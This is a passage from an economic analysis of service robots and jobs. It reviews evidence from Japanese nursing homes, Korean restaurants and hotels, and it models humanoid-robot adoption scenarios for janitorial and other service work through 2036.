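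Even a much smaller percentage fall in hours at rival firms can outweigh the growth at firms that adopt robots. Only 6.8% of the workers in the Dutch sample were at firms that adopted robots at any point, so adding 4% to their hours raises the total by about 0.3%. A fall of about 0.3% at all the other firms would cancel that out. The same problem affects any study that looks only at the hotels, restaurants or nursing homes that bought robots.

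In the Dutch data, after a firm adopted robots, wages fell by about 5% for manual workers with routine tasks and rose by about 3.5% for everyone else. This is partly because firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots could not do. When the researchers followed the same individuals over time, the gain shrank to 1.5% and the loss shrank to about 1%, a loss too small to distinguish from no change. Strict Dutch rules on dismissal may have delayed job losses.

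In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, Humlum (2021) found that Danish firms that adopted robots raised output by 20% and spent 20% less on production workers' wages, but their total wage bill rose by 8% because they hired more technicians and engineers. To estimate the effect on all Danish workers, including those at firms without robots, Humlum built a model of the whole economy in which firms decide when to buy robots and workers decide when to change occupation. Humlum estimated that robots raised average real wages by 0.8% but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by 5.4%.

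Older production workers lost the most, because they had less time to benefit from a new career. The losses would have been about eight times as large if workers had been unable to switch occupations. This estimate comes from a model rather than a direct comparison, but it suggests that the most important question for service workers is whether they could move into other occupations.

### Do the results apply to services?

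Installing an industrial robot is expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about two-thirds of the cost to local specialists who install, program and maintain it. Mileni Munari argues that automation is concentrated among industry leaders partly because large firms can spread such fixed costs over more output. In the Netherlands, the top 2.5% of firms by value added had more than 35% of the robots. A robot that learns a new task from an hour of recordings would need much less programming, so small hotels and restaurants could start using robots sooner than small factories did.

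General-purpose robots could also learn the new tasks that displaced workers move to. When a German car plant installed a welding robot, the welder could often move to a job that the robot could not do. If a hotel's robot learns to make beds, the housekeeper may move to restocking towels, but the hotel could then teach the robot that as well. Workers would have less time to adjust, and new tasks would protect them only until robots learned them. Current robots are still far from being able to learn new tasks this way.

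A more basic limitation of the American estimates is that Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes people do all the work in local services. That was reasonable for the 1990s, but it leaves out robots doing service work. The robot data also divide manufacturing into 13 industries but put most private services into a single category, so the exposure measure cannot distinguish a town full of hotels from one full of offices.

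Local services differ from factory goods in who benefits when prices fall. A car plant's customers live all over the country, so the town with the robots loses jobs while people elsewhere get cheaper cars. A restaurant's customers mostly live nearby. If robots make meals cheaper, local people have more to spend at other local businesses, so the gap between local and national job losses should be smaller. A restaurant that won customers with low prices might also put staff at nearby rivals out of work.

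Lower prices would probably raise demand more for some services than for others. If office cleaning became 10% cheaper, few companies would have their offices cleaned 10% more often. Cheaper restaurant meals could draw people away from cooking at home, and cheaper care could reach many people who now go without. The productivity effect is therefore likely to protect janitors less than cooks or care aides.

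The biggest difference between industrial robots and service robots may be where displaced workers can go. In Germany, business services grew as manufacturing shrank. In the American industrial heartland, Acemoglu told Brown, displaced factory workers "take other jobs from lower wage workers" while demand for retail and other service jobs falls. Services could absorb some of these workers because robots were not doing service work. If robots took over cleaning and food preparation, displaced service workers and any displaced factory workers would lose that option.

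Home care could absorb some displaced workers. The other five occupations listed at the start have about 8.8 million jobs, so a 10% fall would remove about 880,000. Based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection, home care will add about 420,000 jobs in five years. Even if displaced workers took all of these, more than half would have to find work elsewhere, and the people who would otherwise have become aides would need other jobs too.

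A cleaner who became an aide would not necessarily take a pay cut, since the two jobs pay almost the same, but hundreds of thousands of extra applicants would make it easier for care agencies to avoid raising wages. Industrial robots had a similar effect on people who never worked near them. In areas with more robots, the clearest wage losses were among the lowest-paid third of workers.

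## What robots have done to jobs in service workplaces

Some nursing homes, restaurants and hotels have used robots for years, so researchers can study what happened to their staff. Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more people than similar homes without them. In South Korean restaurants, robots that carry trays have had little visible effect on staff numbers, while ordering kiosks may have reduced staff slightly. Most of these machines do not grasp or move objects by themselves, so the results are limited evidence about robots that make beds or wash dishes.

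### Robot subsidies and nursing-home staff

In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) studied 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, of which 26% had at least one robot. Japan defines a robot broadly, as any device that senses something, makes a decision and acts on it. The most common kind, found in 15% of homes, monitors residents and alerts staff when someone gets out of bed or falls. About 8% of homes had devices for lifting residents, many of them worn by the care worker, and 5% had robots that help residents move around, bathe or use the toilet.

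Comparing nursing homes with and without robots could mislead, because homes that struggle to hire may be the ones that buy robots. The researchers therefore used regional subsidies as an instrument for robot adoption. Japan's prefectures typically paid half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000, and the number of robots they planned to subsidise ranged from none to more than one per nursing home.

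With a single instrument, the method comes down to a division:

effect of robots on staff = (effect of subsidies on staff) ÷ (effect of subsidies on robot adoption)

Each additional robot planned per home raised the chance that a home had a robot by 43 percentage points. The study's results imply that it also raised the number of care workers by about 12%. Dividing 12% by 0.43 gives the estimated effect of having robots, a 28% increase in care workers.

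| Staff | Simple comparison | Estimate using subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +4% | +28% |
| Nurses | +7% | +39% |
| All staff | +6% | +26% |
| Care workers on regular contracts | +3% | −8% |
| Care workers on flexible contracts | +8% | About double |

The two estimates for regular contracts are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the only measurable growth was in flexible jobs, which are often part-time and have fewer benefits. Robots also made managers 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff, a problem reported by about a third of all homes.

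The effect on pay is unclear. In an appendix to their May 2026 working paper, Eggleston and colleagues mention lower wages for nurses in homes with robots and suggest that these nurses may have worked fewer night shifts. The article published in August gives no estimate of the effect on pay, but its simple averages show almost the same monthly pay for nurses in homes with and without robots.

An increase of 28% is surprisingly large. The average home had 42 care workers, so it would gain about 12, mostly because of bed sensors and lifting aids. The division also magnifies any flaw in the instrument. If prefectures that planned one more robot per home had 5% more care workers for an unrelated reason, the estimate would be about 12 percentage points too high.

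Such a flaw is possible because local governments asked nursing homes whether they intended to buy robots, then used the answers to draw up their plans. Homes that were expanding might have planned to buy robots and hire staff at the same time. However, prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and the researchers adjusted for other subsidies to care homes. They could not repeat the analysis for 2018 because so many prefectures had introduced subsidies that too little regional variation remained.

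A study from Stanford's Shorenstein APARC compares staffing levels at care homes in a single year, although the centre's summary, *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, describes a comparison of staffing trends. The survey does not allow researchers to follow a home over time, so the study cannot show whether a particular home hired people after buying a robot.

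It also counts people instead of hours. Suppose a home has 30 full-time care workers and 12 who work half-time. If it replaces 6 of the full-time workers with 12 half-time ones, the headcount rises from 42 to 48 while the hours of care stay the same. The estimate for regular staff is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the one in full-time workers in this example. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the total amount of work rose or fell.

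### Following nursing homes from 2020 to 2022

Three of the same researchers also surveyed nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022, which let them compare changes within homes. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) reports that homes that added robots also tended to gain staff and keep them longer. The study was later published in *Labour Economics*.

The increases were much smaller than in the subsidy study. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, a 10% increase in robots was associated with about 0.3% more caregivers. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses. That is one more worker for every six or seven extra robots. This is more believable than 12 extra workers, although adding robots to a home that already has some is different from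 buying the first one.

The quality of care also improved. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a think-tank summary of the study, reports that pressure ulcers decreased by 26%, falls at night decreased by 7%, and staff restrained residents less often. However, robots that help residents move were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail people tried to do more by themselves.

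The researchers also found that as robots took over a larger share of monitoring and lifting, care workers spent more of their effort on what the study calls "human touch" tasks. People who expect jobs to change would predict this. But ITIF reports that the number of full-time care workers fell by 3%, even though total employment rose. Yong Suk Lee said in Engineers Ireland's *Study using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention* that robots were associated with more demand for part-time and less experienced workers.

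Following the same homes across both surveys removes the effect of differences that stay constant, such as location. But a new manager could have both bought robots and treated staff better, and the pandemic disrupted nursing homes between the surveys. The results are therefore correlations, as Eggleston and colleagues point out.

### How much the labour shortage matters

Japanese nursing homes had strong reasons to keep their workers. The number of job offers per applicant in care was about twice the national average, while care workers earned only 7% more than the average minimum wage in 2017. If a lifting aid prevents a back injury and a care worker stays, the home avoids a vacancy it might not be able to fill. Where applicants are plentiful, a home could replace a worker who left within weeks, so robots would do less to raise employment.

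The government also sets the price of care, so a home could not use its savings to undercut a rival. All the homes in the subsidy study were non-profit, so they had no shareholders asking them to cut staff. A hotel chain might behave quite differently.

Neither study can show how much of the result depends on the shortage of workers, because nearly all of Japan had one. Eggleston and colleagues adjusted for local shortages, but this does not show whether robots had a different effect where workers were easier to find. Researchers could test that by estimating the effect separately for areas with severe and mild shortages.

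Robots do not always make care work easier. *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics* cites evidence that robots used to move residents increased staff workload. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a Japanese case study, notes that about half of the facilities that introduced robotic care equipment do not seem to use it effectively.

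Workers who fear for their jobs may also leave. Washington State University's *Robot-phobia could exacerbate hotel, restaurant labor shortage* (2024) describes a survey of more than 620 hotel and food service employees. Those who were more afraid of being replaced reported more stress and a stronger intention to quit, and the link was stronger among people who had worked with robots. The survey measured intentions, not actual departures, but it is a reason to doubt that better retention in nursing homes would carry over to hotels.

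### Tray robots and ordering kiosks in South Korea

South Korean restaurants use serving robots and ordering kiosks, which affect the same staff in different ways. The robots only carry food, while the kiosks let customers order without staff. Kiosks are not robots, but they show what can happen when a machine takes a whole task away from workers.

ノ (2023), in *外食サービス産業における技術普及と雇用の変化*, a presentation from the Korea Labor Institute, surveyed restaurants about both machines.

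| | Serving robots | Ordering kiosks |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants surveyed | 34 | 104 |
| Workers that one machine replaces | 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Staff numbers fell | 9% | 23% |
| Staff numbers did not change | 79% | 57% |
| Staff numbers rose | 12% | 20% |
| Average number of workers missing | 4.2 | 0.8 |

The last row helps explain the others. Restaurants with serving robots typically had two to five, which the owners estimated did the work of one to four people. These restaurants were short of at least that many workers, so the robots could do a lot of work without anyone losing a job. However, the figures are self-reported, with no comparison group and a very small sample of robot users.

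A larger survey by the Korea Employment Information Service, a government agency, covered around 2,000 restaurants and pubs. According to QSR Media's *Digital kiosks in South Korea reduce restaurant staff by 11.5%*, restaurants that introduced kiosks lost an average of 0.21 sales and serving workers each, or about one for every five restaurants. Ordering tablets reduced the number of these workers by 7.5%, and serving robots had no significant effect. QSR Media does not explain how the agency separated the effect of the machines from other changes in the restaurants.

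The remaining staff at restaurants with kiosks worked about two hours more a week. Those extra hours would have made up almost 80% of the lost labour if each lost job was for 20 hours a week, or about 40% if each was full-time. Counting lost jobs therefore exaggerates how much work the kiosks took over.

The best comparison between restaurants with and without kiosks found no clear change in paid staff. *Technology adoption and jobs* (Yoon, 2023) used surveys of 12,224 restaurants between 2018 and 2021, 448 of them with kiosks, and compared restaurants of the same type, in the same area and year, with similar sales and customer numbers. Part-time workers at restaurants with kiosks earned about 15% less a month, and there was one fewer unpaid family helper for every eight of these restaurants.

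Yoon's estimates are too imprecise to rule out kiosks having removed 0.21 workers per restaurant, so the two results do not contradict each other. Comparing restaurants with similar sales also leaves out any staff hired because a kiosk increased sales. The surveys covered different restaurants each year, so Yoon could not follow a restaurant before and after it bought a kiosk.

The evidence on serving robots is weaker because so few restaurants have them. In a 2023 survey cited in *외식업의 서비스 로봇 도입과 일터의 변화* (조, 2026), only 0.2% of South Korean restaurants used any robot. The government agency may have reached too few restaurants with robots to detect an effect.

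Individual restaurants can cut staff sharply. 조 interviewed an owner who replaced five of six servers with six robots and a table-ordering system, and reported saving about 12 million won ($9,000) a month. Servers told 조 that a robot does about half a person's work, so six robots would replace only three people. The ordering system presumably took over some of the remaining work, and customers had to lift their own plates off the robots.

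Another of 조's interviewees worked at a buffet where robots collected dirty dishes. Before the robots, staff sorted dishes onto a cart as they cleared tables. With the robots, customers piled everything into large tubs, which staff had to lift and replace. The interviewee compared working with the robots to having a slow colleague who needs a lot of help.

### From helping with the job to doing it

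The nursing-home results are good evidence that some robots and workers complement each other. A fall sensor is useful only if someone comes to help, and a wearable lifting aid needs a care worker to wear it. By contrast, a robot that makes beds by itself does work that a housekeeper would otherwise do.

A robot could also improve retention while displacing workers. A bed-making robot would reduce the strain on housekeepers' backs, so fewer might quit, but the hotel would need fewer of them for the same number of rooms. The remaining housekeepers might still say in a survey that they liked the robot.

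A labour shortage prevents displacement only until robots have taken over the work of the missing staff. The Korean restaurants with serving robots had an average of 21 workers and were short of another 4.2, so robots could have taken over about 17% of the work before replacing anyone. That shortage is unusually large. *Desperate restaurant owners turn to robots, day laborers amid worker shortage* reports a 4.4% shortage across the country's food and drink sector. In the earlier example of a housekeeper's shift, robots took over 44% of the work, far more than either shortage would cover.

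### Hotels without staff, and staff as teachers

The best-known attempt to run a hotel with robots is Japan's Henn-na Hotel, which opened near Nagasaki in 2015. Robots worked at reception and carried luggage, but the hotel's founder, Hideo Sawada, acknowledged at the opening that they could not make beds. In 2019, The Wall Street Journal reported that the hotel had removed more than half of its 243 robots. Some had created work for the staff, and the in-room assistants woke guests by responding to snoring as if it were a request.

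This failure is weak evidence about robots that learn to handle objects, because the hotel had none. It is better evidence that a hotel can advertise itself as run by robots while people still do most of the housekeeping. *Robot baristas in South Korea push automation forward*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that the South Korean chain Dal.komm Coffee had 45 outlets with robot baristas. People may still have done some of the work at these outlets, such as cleaning the machines and refilling the beans.

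The Chinese robot maker Pudu plans a robot hotel in Shenzhen. The plan shows what the company wants to sell, but the hotel will be useful evidence about jobs only once it has ordinary guests and an outsider has counted everyone who works there, including technicians, remote operators and any contractors who clean the rooms.

Some hotels in Singapore are recording their housekeepers' movements to train robots. This could produce a lot of data cheaply, because the housekeepers are already doing the work. Fifty full-time housekeepers would record about 100,000 hours a year, as much as Xiaomi used from people working without robots. The hotel recordings would be much less varied but would show the tasks and rooms that a housekeeping robot has to deal with.

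The recordings could also show how long each task takes, which is the main information missing from estimates of how much of the job robots could do. However, recording a task does not show that a robot can do it.

Housekeepers may reasonably object to training their own replacements. A hotel pays for an hour of cleaning once, but a recording of that hour could train robots for hundreds of other hotels. Paying housekeepers an extra $2 per recorded hour would cost $200,000 for 100,000 hours. Figure's chief executive planned to spend $100 million on data in 2026, so robotics companies could afford to pay them considerably more.

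### Customers who did not buy the service before

Robots displace fewer workers if they mostly serve customers who would otherwise have gone without the service. Tau's chief executive made this argument about home cleaning, where many early customers had rarely or never hired a cleaner. But cleaners could still lose work even if a high share of customers are new.

Suppose 100 households in a neighbourhood employ cleaners. A cheap robot service then attracts 100 households that never had a cleaner and 30 that give up theirs. About 77% of the robot service's customers are new to paid cleaning, but the cleaners have lost 30% of their work. Researchers would have to survey the cleaners' former customers as well as the robot company's current ones to measure displacement.

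New business can create jobs when robots do only part of the work. ノ describes a restaurant where ordering at the table helped it serve more customers, so the owner added tables and hired more people for the dining room and kitchen. Of the owners with kiosks surveyed in ノ, 59% said they would hire someone if sales rose, 20% said they would add a kiosk, and the rest said they would consider both. Some of the extra sales may be taken from rivals, as with the Dutch firms that bought robots.

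The evidence from nursing homes is mixed. In the surveys from 2020 and 2022, homes with more monitoring and lifting robots had more residents and longer waiting lists. Better care may have attracted people, possibly from other homes. Lower prices can't explain the difference because the government sets them. The subsidy study found no significant effect on revenue, perhaps because the homes were nearly full. The average home for long-term residents had 62 residents and, at the typical occupancy of 97%, would have had only about two empty beds. Even with robots, such a home would have to add rooms to care for many more people.

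## How quickly adoption could reach millions of jobs

Robots can reduce employment across a whole country only if manufacturers build enough of them and employers keep them busy. The amount of work they do depends on four numbers:

full-time jobs' worth of work = *R* × *u* × *h* × *s*

Service robots do the work of *R* × *u* × *h* × *s* full-time employees, where *R* is the number of robots in use, *u* is the share of them that do service work, *h* is their working hours relative to a full-time employee's, and *s* is their speed relative to a person's, counting only finished work. If 100,000 robots all do service work, run for twice a full-time employee's hours and work at half a person's speed, they do the work of 100,000 people.

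This is an upper limit on displacement, because some of the work may be for customers who never paid for the service before, and the robots may need operators. With one operator for every ten robots, the 100,000 robots in the example would need 20,000 full-time operators, so they would save the labour of only 80,000 people.

### How many robots there are

Market researchers disagree about how many humanoid robots companies have shipped.

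| Organisation that made the count | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 13,000 | |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Over 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | | 19,100 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | | Over 30,000 |
| Committee of 100, a Chinese industry group (China only) | | Over 40,000 |

Omdia's count includes 5,168 robots from AGIBOT and 4,200 from Unitree (TechNode, 2026). Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most, according to Fortune (2026). The two highest counts for 2026 come from Chinese industry groups (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026; Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). Both groups have an interest in showing a thriving industry, and the counts may also differ in which machines they include.

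Shipments of humanoid robots are still rising. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

Most of these robots don't do service work. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments in 2025. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) put entertainment, data production and research at over 60% of shipments, service and guidance at about 19%, manufacturing at 13% and warehousing at 5%. Counterpoint does not list rental separately but notes that one AGIBOT model is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows.

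"Service and guidance" is a broad category that includes robots that greet visitors and robots in unstaffed pharmacies. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Robots that show people around a theme park may save some labour, but their use is little evidence that robots will soon do manual work there, such as cleaning toilets.

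The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It counts about 7,000 humanoids taller than 140 cm sold in 2025 and describes them as intended for commercial and professional uses other than research and entertainment. That would be roughly 40% to 55% of all humanoids shipped that year, far more than IDC's breakdown allows. The federation may be classifying robots by their intended use, while IDC looked at where they were actually used. The federation also reports that many current uses require teleoperation.

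Humanoids do little service work today, by a rough calculation. Counterpoint's figure for 2025 is 16,000 robots, and it expects 50,000 for 2026, for a total of 66,000. If 19% of them did service work full-time at 40% of human speed, they would do the work of about 5,000 people worldwide, compared with 13.1 million jobs in the six American occupations listed at the start.

The calculation leaves out non-humanoid robots, such as a laundry's fixed folding arms. Companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots of all kinds in 2025. Nearly half transported goods, most hospitality robots gave information or guided people, and most cleaning robots cleaned floors. Few of these robots need to learn to handle objects.

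### Three scenarios

The scenarios below start from 50,000 robots shipped in 2026 and assume that each one lasts three years, as in the earlier cost example. Each growth rate has a precedent or a published forecast behind it:

- In the slow scenario, shipments grow by 25% a year, about as fast as sales of professional service robots grew in 2025.
- In the middle scenario, they grow by 50% a year. Unitree's revenue grew by 56% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).
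- In the fast scenario, they double every year until 2031 and then grow by 50% a year. IDC forecasts growth of nearly 95% a year to 2030.

The other inputs are assumptions, as is the American share of the robots, which is 20% in every scenario. That share is probably too high, since the United States installed only about 6% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025 and now limits imports of foreign-made mobile robots. China accounted for about 78% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures reported in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

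| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots shipped in 2031 | 153,000 | 380,000 | 1.6 million |
| Robots in use at the end of 2031 | 372,000 | 802,000 | 2.8 million |
| Share doing service work | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Hours relative to a full-time worker | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Speed relative to a person | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| **Jobs' worth of service work, 2031** | | | |
| World | 30,000 | 216,000 | 1.8 million |
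| United States | 6,000 | 43,000 | 358,000 |
| **Jobs' worth of service work, 2036** | | | |
| World | 91,000 | 1.6 million | 16 million |
| United States | 18,000 | 329,000 | 3.3 million |

Janitors and cleaners hold about 2.2 million American jobs. To push their employment 10% below its trend, robots would have to displace the work of about 220,000 full-time workers, or somewhat fewer if many of the lost jobs were part-time.

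By 2031, only the fast scenario reaches 220,000, and only if about 60% of American service robots do janitorial work. If the robots were spread across the six occupations in proportion to employment, they would do 2.7% of the work in each. By 2036, the fast scenario is well past the threshold in all six. The middle scenario passes it for janitors only if two-thirds of the robots do janitorial work, and the slow scenario stays far below it.

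The growth rate affects the estimate most. In the middle scenario, American robots do 43,000 jobs' worth of work in 2031. Using the slow scenario's growth rate lowers this to 20,000, and using the fast one raises it to 151,000. Making the same changes to hours, speed or the share of robots doing service work gives only 29,000 to 58,000. Growth matters even more by 2036, because it compounds.

If a quarter of American service robots worked as janitors and the other inputs kept their middle values, shipments would have to almost triple every year, to about 11 million in 2031, to reach the threshold by then. That is roughly the current pace, since Counterpoint expects shipments in 2026 to be 3.1 times those of 2025. But tripling shipments is much easier from 16,000 than from several million, and most of the growth so far has come from customers who wanted robots for shows, research and data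 collection, markets that are unlikely to need millions of machines.

The inputs also depend on one another. Few employers would buy a robot that needs help 15 times an hour, so shipments for service work can keep doubling only if reliability and speed improve. A breakthrough in reliability would raise the growth rate, the share of robots in service work and their finished output together, perhaps close to their fast values. If robots didn't become good enough to sell widely, these inputs would all stay low. The middle scenario is therefore less likely than it looks.

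Shipment forecasts are unreliable and could be too high or too low. In July 2024, Omdia (2024) forecast that the industry would ship 38,000 humanoid robots in 2030. By Counterpoint's count, the industry shipped more than that in the first nine months of 2026. Omdia now thinks annual shipments could exceed a million by the early 2030s, according to Fortune.

Companies can also be too optimistic. In July 2026, AGIBOT expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots during the year, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped about 14,300 in the first nine months, so it would need to ship over 25,000 in the last three to reach 40,000.

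### Driverless cars

Holson uses driverless cars to show how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a reliable product. He told Scientific American that Waymo, then a Google project, was driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. He waited 15 years, while customers in Phoenix waited 11, because Waymo opened its driverless service to the public there in 2020. If the household robots demonstrated in 2025 are at the stage Waymo's cars had reached in 2009, the same delays would put robots for general housework on sale between 2036 and 2040.

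Waymo's expansion took time even after the technology worked. At the end of 2025, five years after the Phoenix launch, it had roughly 2,500 cars. If each ran 16 hours a day, together they did the work of about 7,000 full-time drivers.

The comparison with self-driving cars is probably too pessimistic for most service work, where, as Levine argued, many mistakes do little harm. A laundry can find out within days how often a robot drops a towel. Fatal crashes are so rare among human drivers that a company needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars do better. Robots can also go on sale when they can do just one easy task, such as folding sheets, while a self-driving taxi has to complete the whole journey.

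In other respects, service work is harder for a robot than driving. Driving involves a few controls and a shared set of traffic rules, while a housekeeper handles hundreds of kinds of objects. Home care is more comparable to driving than housekeeping is, because dropping a frail person, like crashing a car, can cause serious injury.

### Industrial robots

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 that year, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. In the fast scenario, humanoid makers would ship that many robots in 2030, only a few years after first shipping 50,000 in a year. By 2036, they would ship about 12 million a year, about 20 times the number of industrial robots installed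 in 2025.

Robot density, the number of robots per worker, is another way to judge the 10% threshold. At the middle scenario's hours and speed, each robot does 0.9 jobs' worth of work, so displacing 220,000 janitors would take about 244,000 robots, or 1,100 for every 10,000 janitors. South Korea has the highest density of industrial robots in the world, at 1,066 per 10,000 manufacturing employees, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). The global average is 152. American building owners would therefore have to go from almost no such robots to roughly South Korea's density in five years, while South Korean factories took decades to reach it.

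Robots that learn from recordings would need much less of the specialist programming that slowed industrial robots, so their use could grow faster than robot use has grown in factories. The density comparison is harder to dismiss, because it measures how many robots employers would need, regardless of how easy they are to install.

### Self-service kiosks

Ordering kiosks and self-checkout tills are cheap, can't collide with anyone and don't need an operator. If even these spread slowly, robots with arms would be unlikely to spread faster. Supermarkets began trying self-checkout in the 1980s, yet the United States still had more than 3 million cashiers in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected their number to fall by about 10% over the following decade, half as fast as the threshold used here. Under 4% of restaurants in the South Korean surveys from 2018 to 2021 had a kiosk.

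Kiosks are a better guide to how fast small businesses adopt a machine than to what happens to jobs afterwards. A kiosk takes over a single task and hands much of it to the customer, while staff still have to fry the chips and wipe the tables. A general-purpose robot could take over one task after another, so each machine might eventually displace much more labour than a kiosk.

### What could slow adoption

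Small employers would struggle to keep a robot busy. An inn that needs three hours of cleaning a day would use its robot for 21 hours a week, about half of a full-time worker's hours. Across the economy, halving the hours each robot works doubles the number needed for the same work. Old buildings also limit where robots can work, because a wheeled robot can't climb stairs and a cook may not have room to pass one in a narrow kitchen.

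Robots also wear out. If they last three years, a third of the fleet needs replacing every year. The fleet of 2.8 million robots in the fast scenario would need more than 900,000 replacements a year, which is more than the number of industrial robots expected for 2029. The robots would also need technicians in every town where they work. The International Federation of Robotics lists maintenance and training costs among the main obstacles to wider use of humanoids, along with safety standards and the lack of a strong business case.

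Factories will compete with hotels and restaurants for the robots. Toyota plans to deploy 400,000 robots in its own and its suppliers' plants and to spend up to $6.4 billion a year on automation from 2028, according to The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026). The total includes conventional robots and replacements for existing equipment, so it is not an order for 400,000 humanoids. A carmaker can buy thousands of robots at once and run them on several shifts, which makes it a more attractive customer than a thousand restaurants. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027.

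### What could speed it up

Renting lets an employer try a robot without paying $20,000 or more upfront, and the supplier bears the risk that a better model will soon make the robot obsolete. Renting is already the most common arrangement for transport robots in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. IDC reports that customers' acceptance of rentals and subscriptions doubled within a year. Hourly rental would also help small employers, because one robot could clean an office in the evening and a restaurant after closing time. The robot would work more hours, but someone would have to move it between sites.

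Chains with identical kitchens could install robots much faster than independent restaurants. AGIBOT told China Daily that its first workstation in a factory took about four months to set up and later copies took one to two weeks. If a chain had 1,000 identical kitchens and 50 installation crews, the crews would finish in 40 weeks at two weeks per kitchen. If every kitchen were different and took four months, they would need almost seven years.

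Software updates can also improve robots that employers already own, which rarely happens with a factory's welding robots. If an update raised a fleet's speed from 40% to 80% of a person's, the same robots would do twice as much work. Official shipment figures would not change, so they could badly understate a sudden jump in capability.

A labour shortage gives employers a reason to buy robots early. These first robots mostly fill vacancies, but they could displace workers later if the shortage ends and employers keep using them.

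### Fewer hires instead of layoffs

Hotels and restaurants could cut jobs quickly without dismissing many people because their staff leave so often. Roughly 5% of the industry's workers have left their employer in a typical month in recent years, most by quitting, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of job turnover. That is about 60 departures a year for every 100 jobs. To reduce employment by 10% in five years, employers would have to eliminate about two jobs in 100 each year, which they could do by not replacing one in every 30 workers who leave.

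The earlier calculation for janitors gave one opening in seven. The figures differ mostly because the janitor calculation counts only people who leave the occupation, while the turnover survey also counts a waiter who moves to another restaurant. Both calculations lead to the same number of lost jobs, but the turnover figure better describes what a manager would see.

A single hotel could reduce its housekeeping staff much faster. If robots did 44% of the housekeeping and the hotel stopped hiring, departures of 5% a month would shrink the staff by 44% in about 11 months. In practice it would probably take longer, because new employees are the most likely to leave and the hotel would no longer have any. People also quit less when other jobs are hard to find. If hotels across a city bought robots at the same time, departures might fall to 2.5% a month. The same reduction would then take almost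 two years, and hotels that didn't want to wait would start laying people off.

Layoff figures would miss jobs lost through unfilled vacancies, and even hiring figures would give little warning. If employment fell 10% over five years, as in the example, monthly hiring would drop from 5% of the workforce to about 4.8%, which would be easy to mistake for a slow season.
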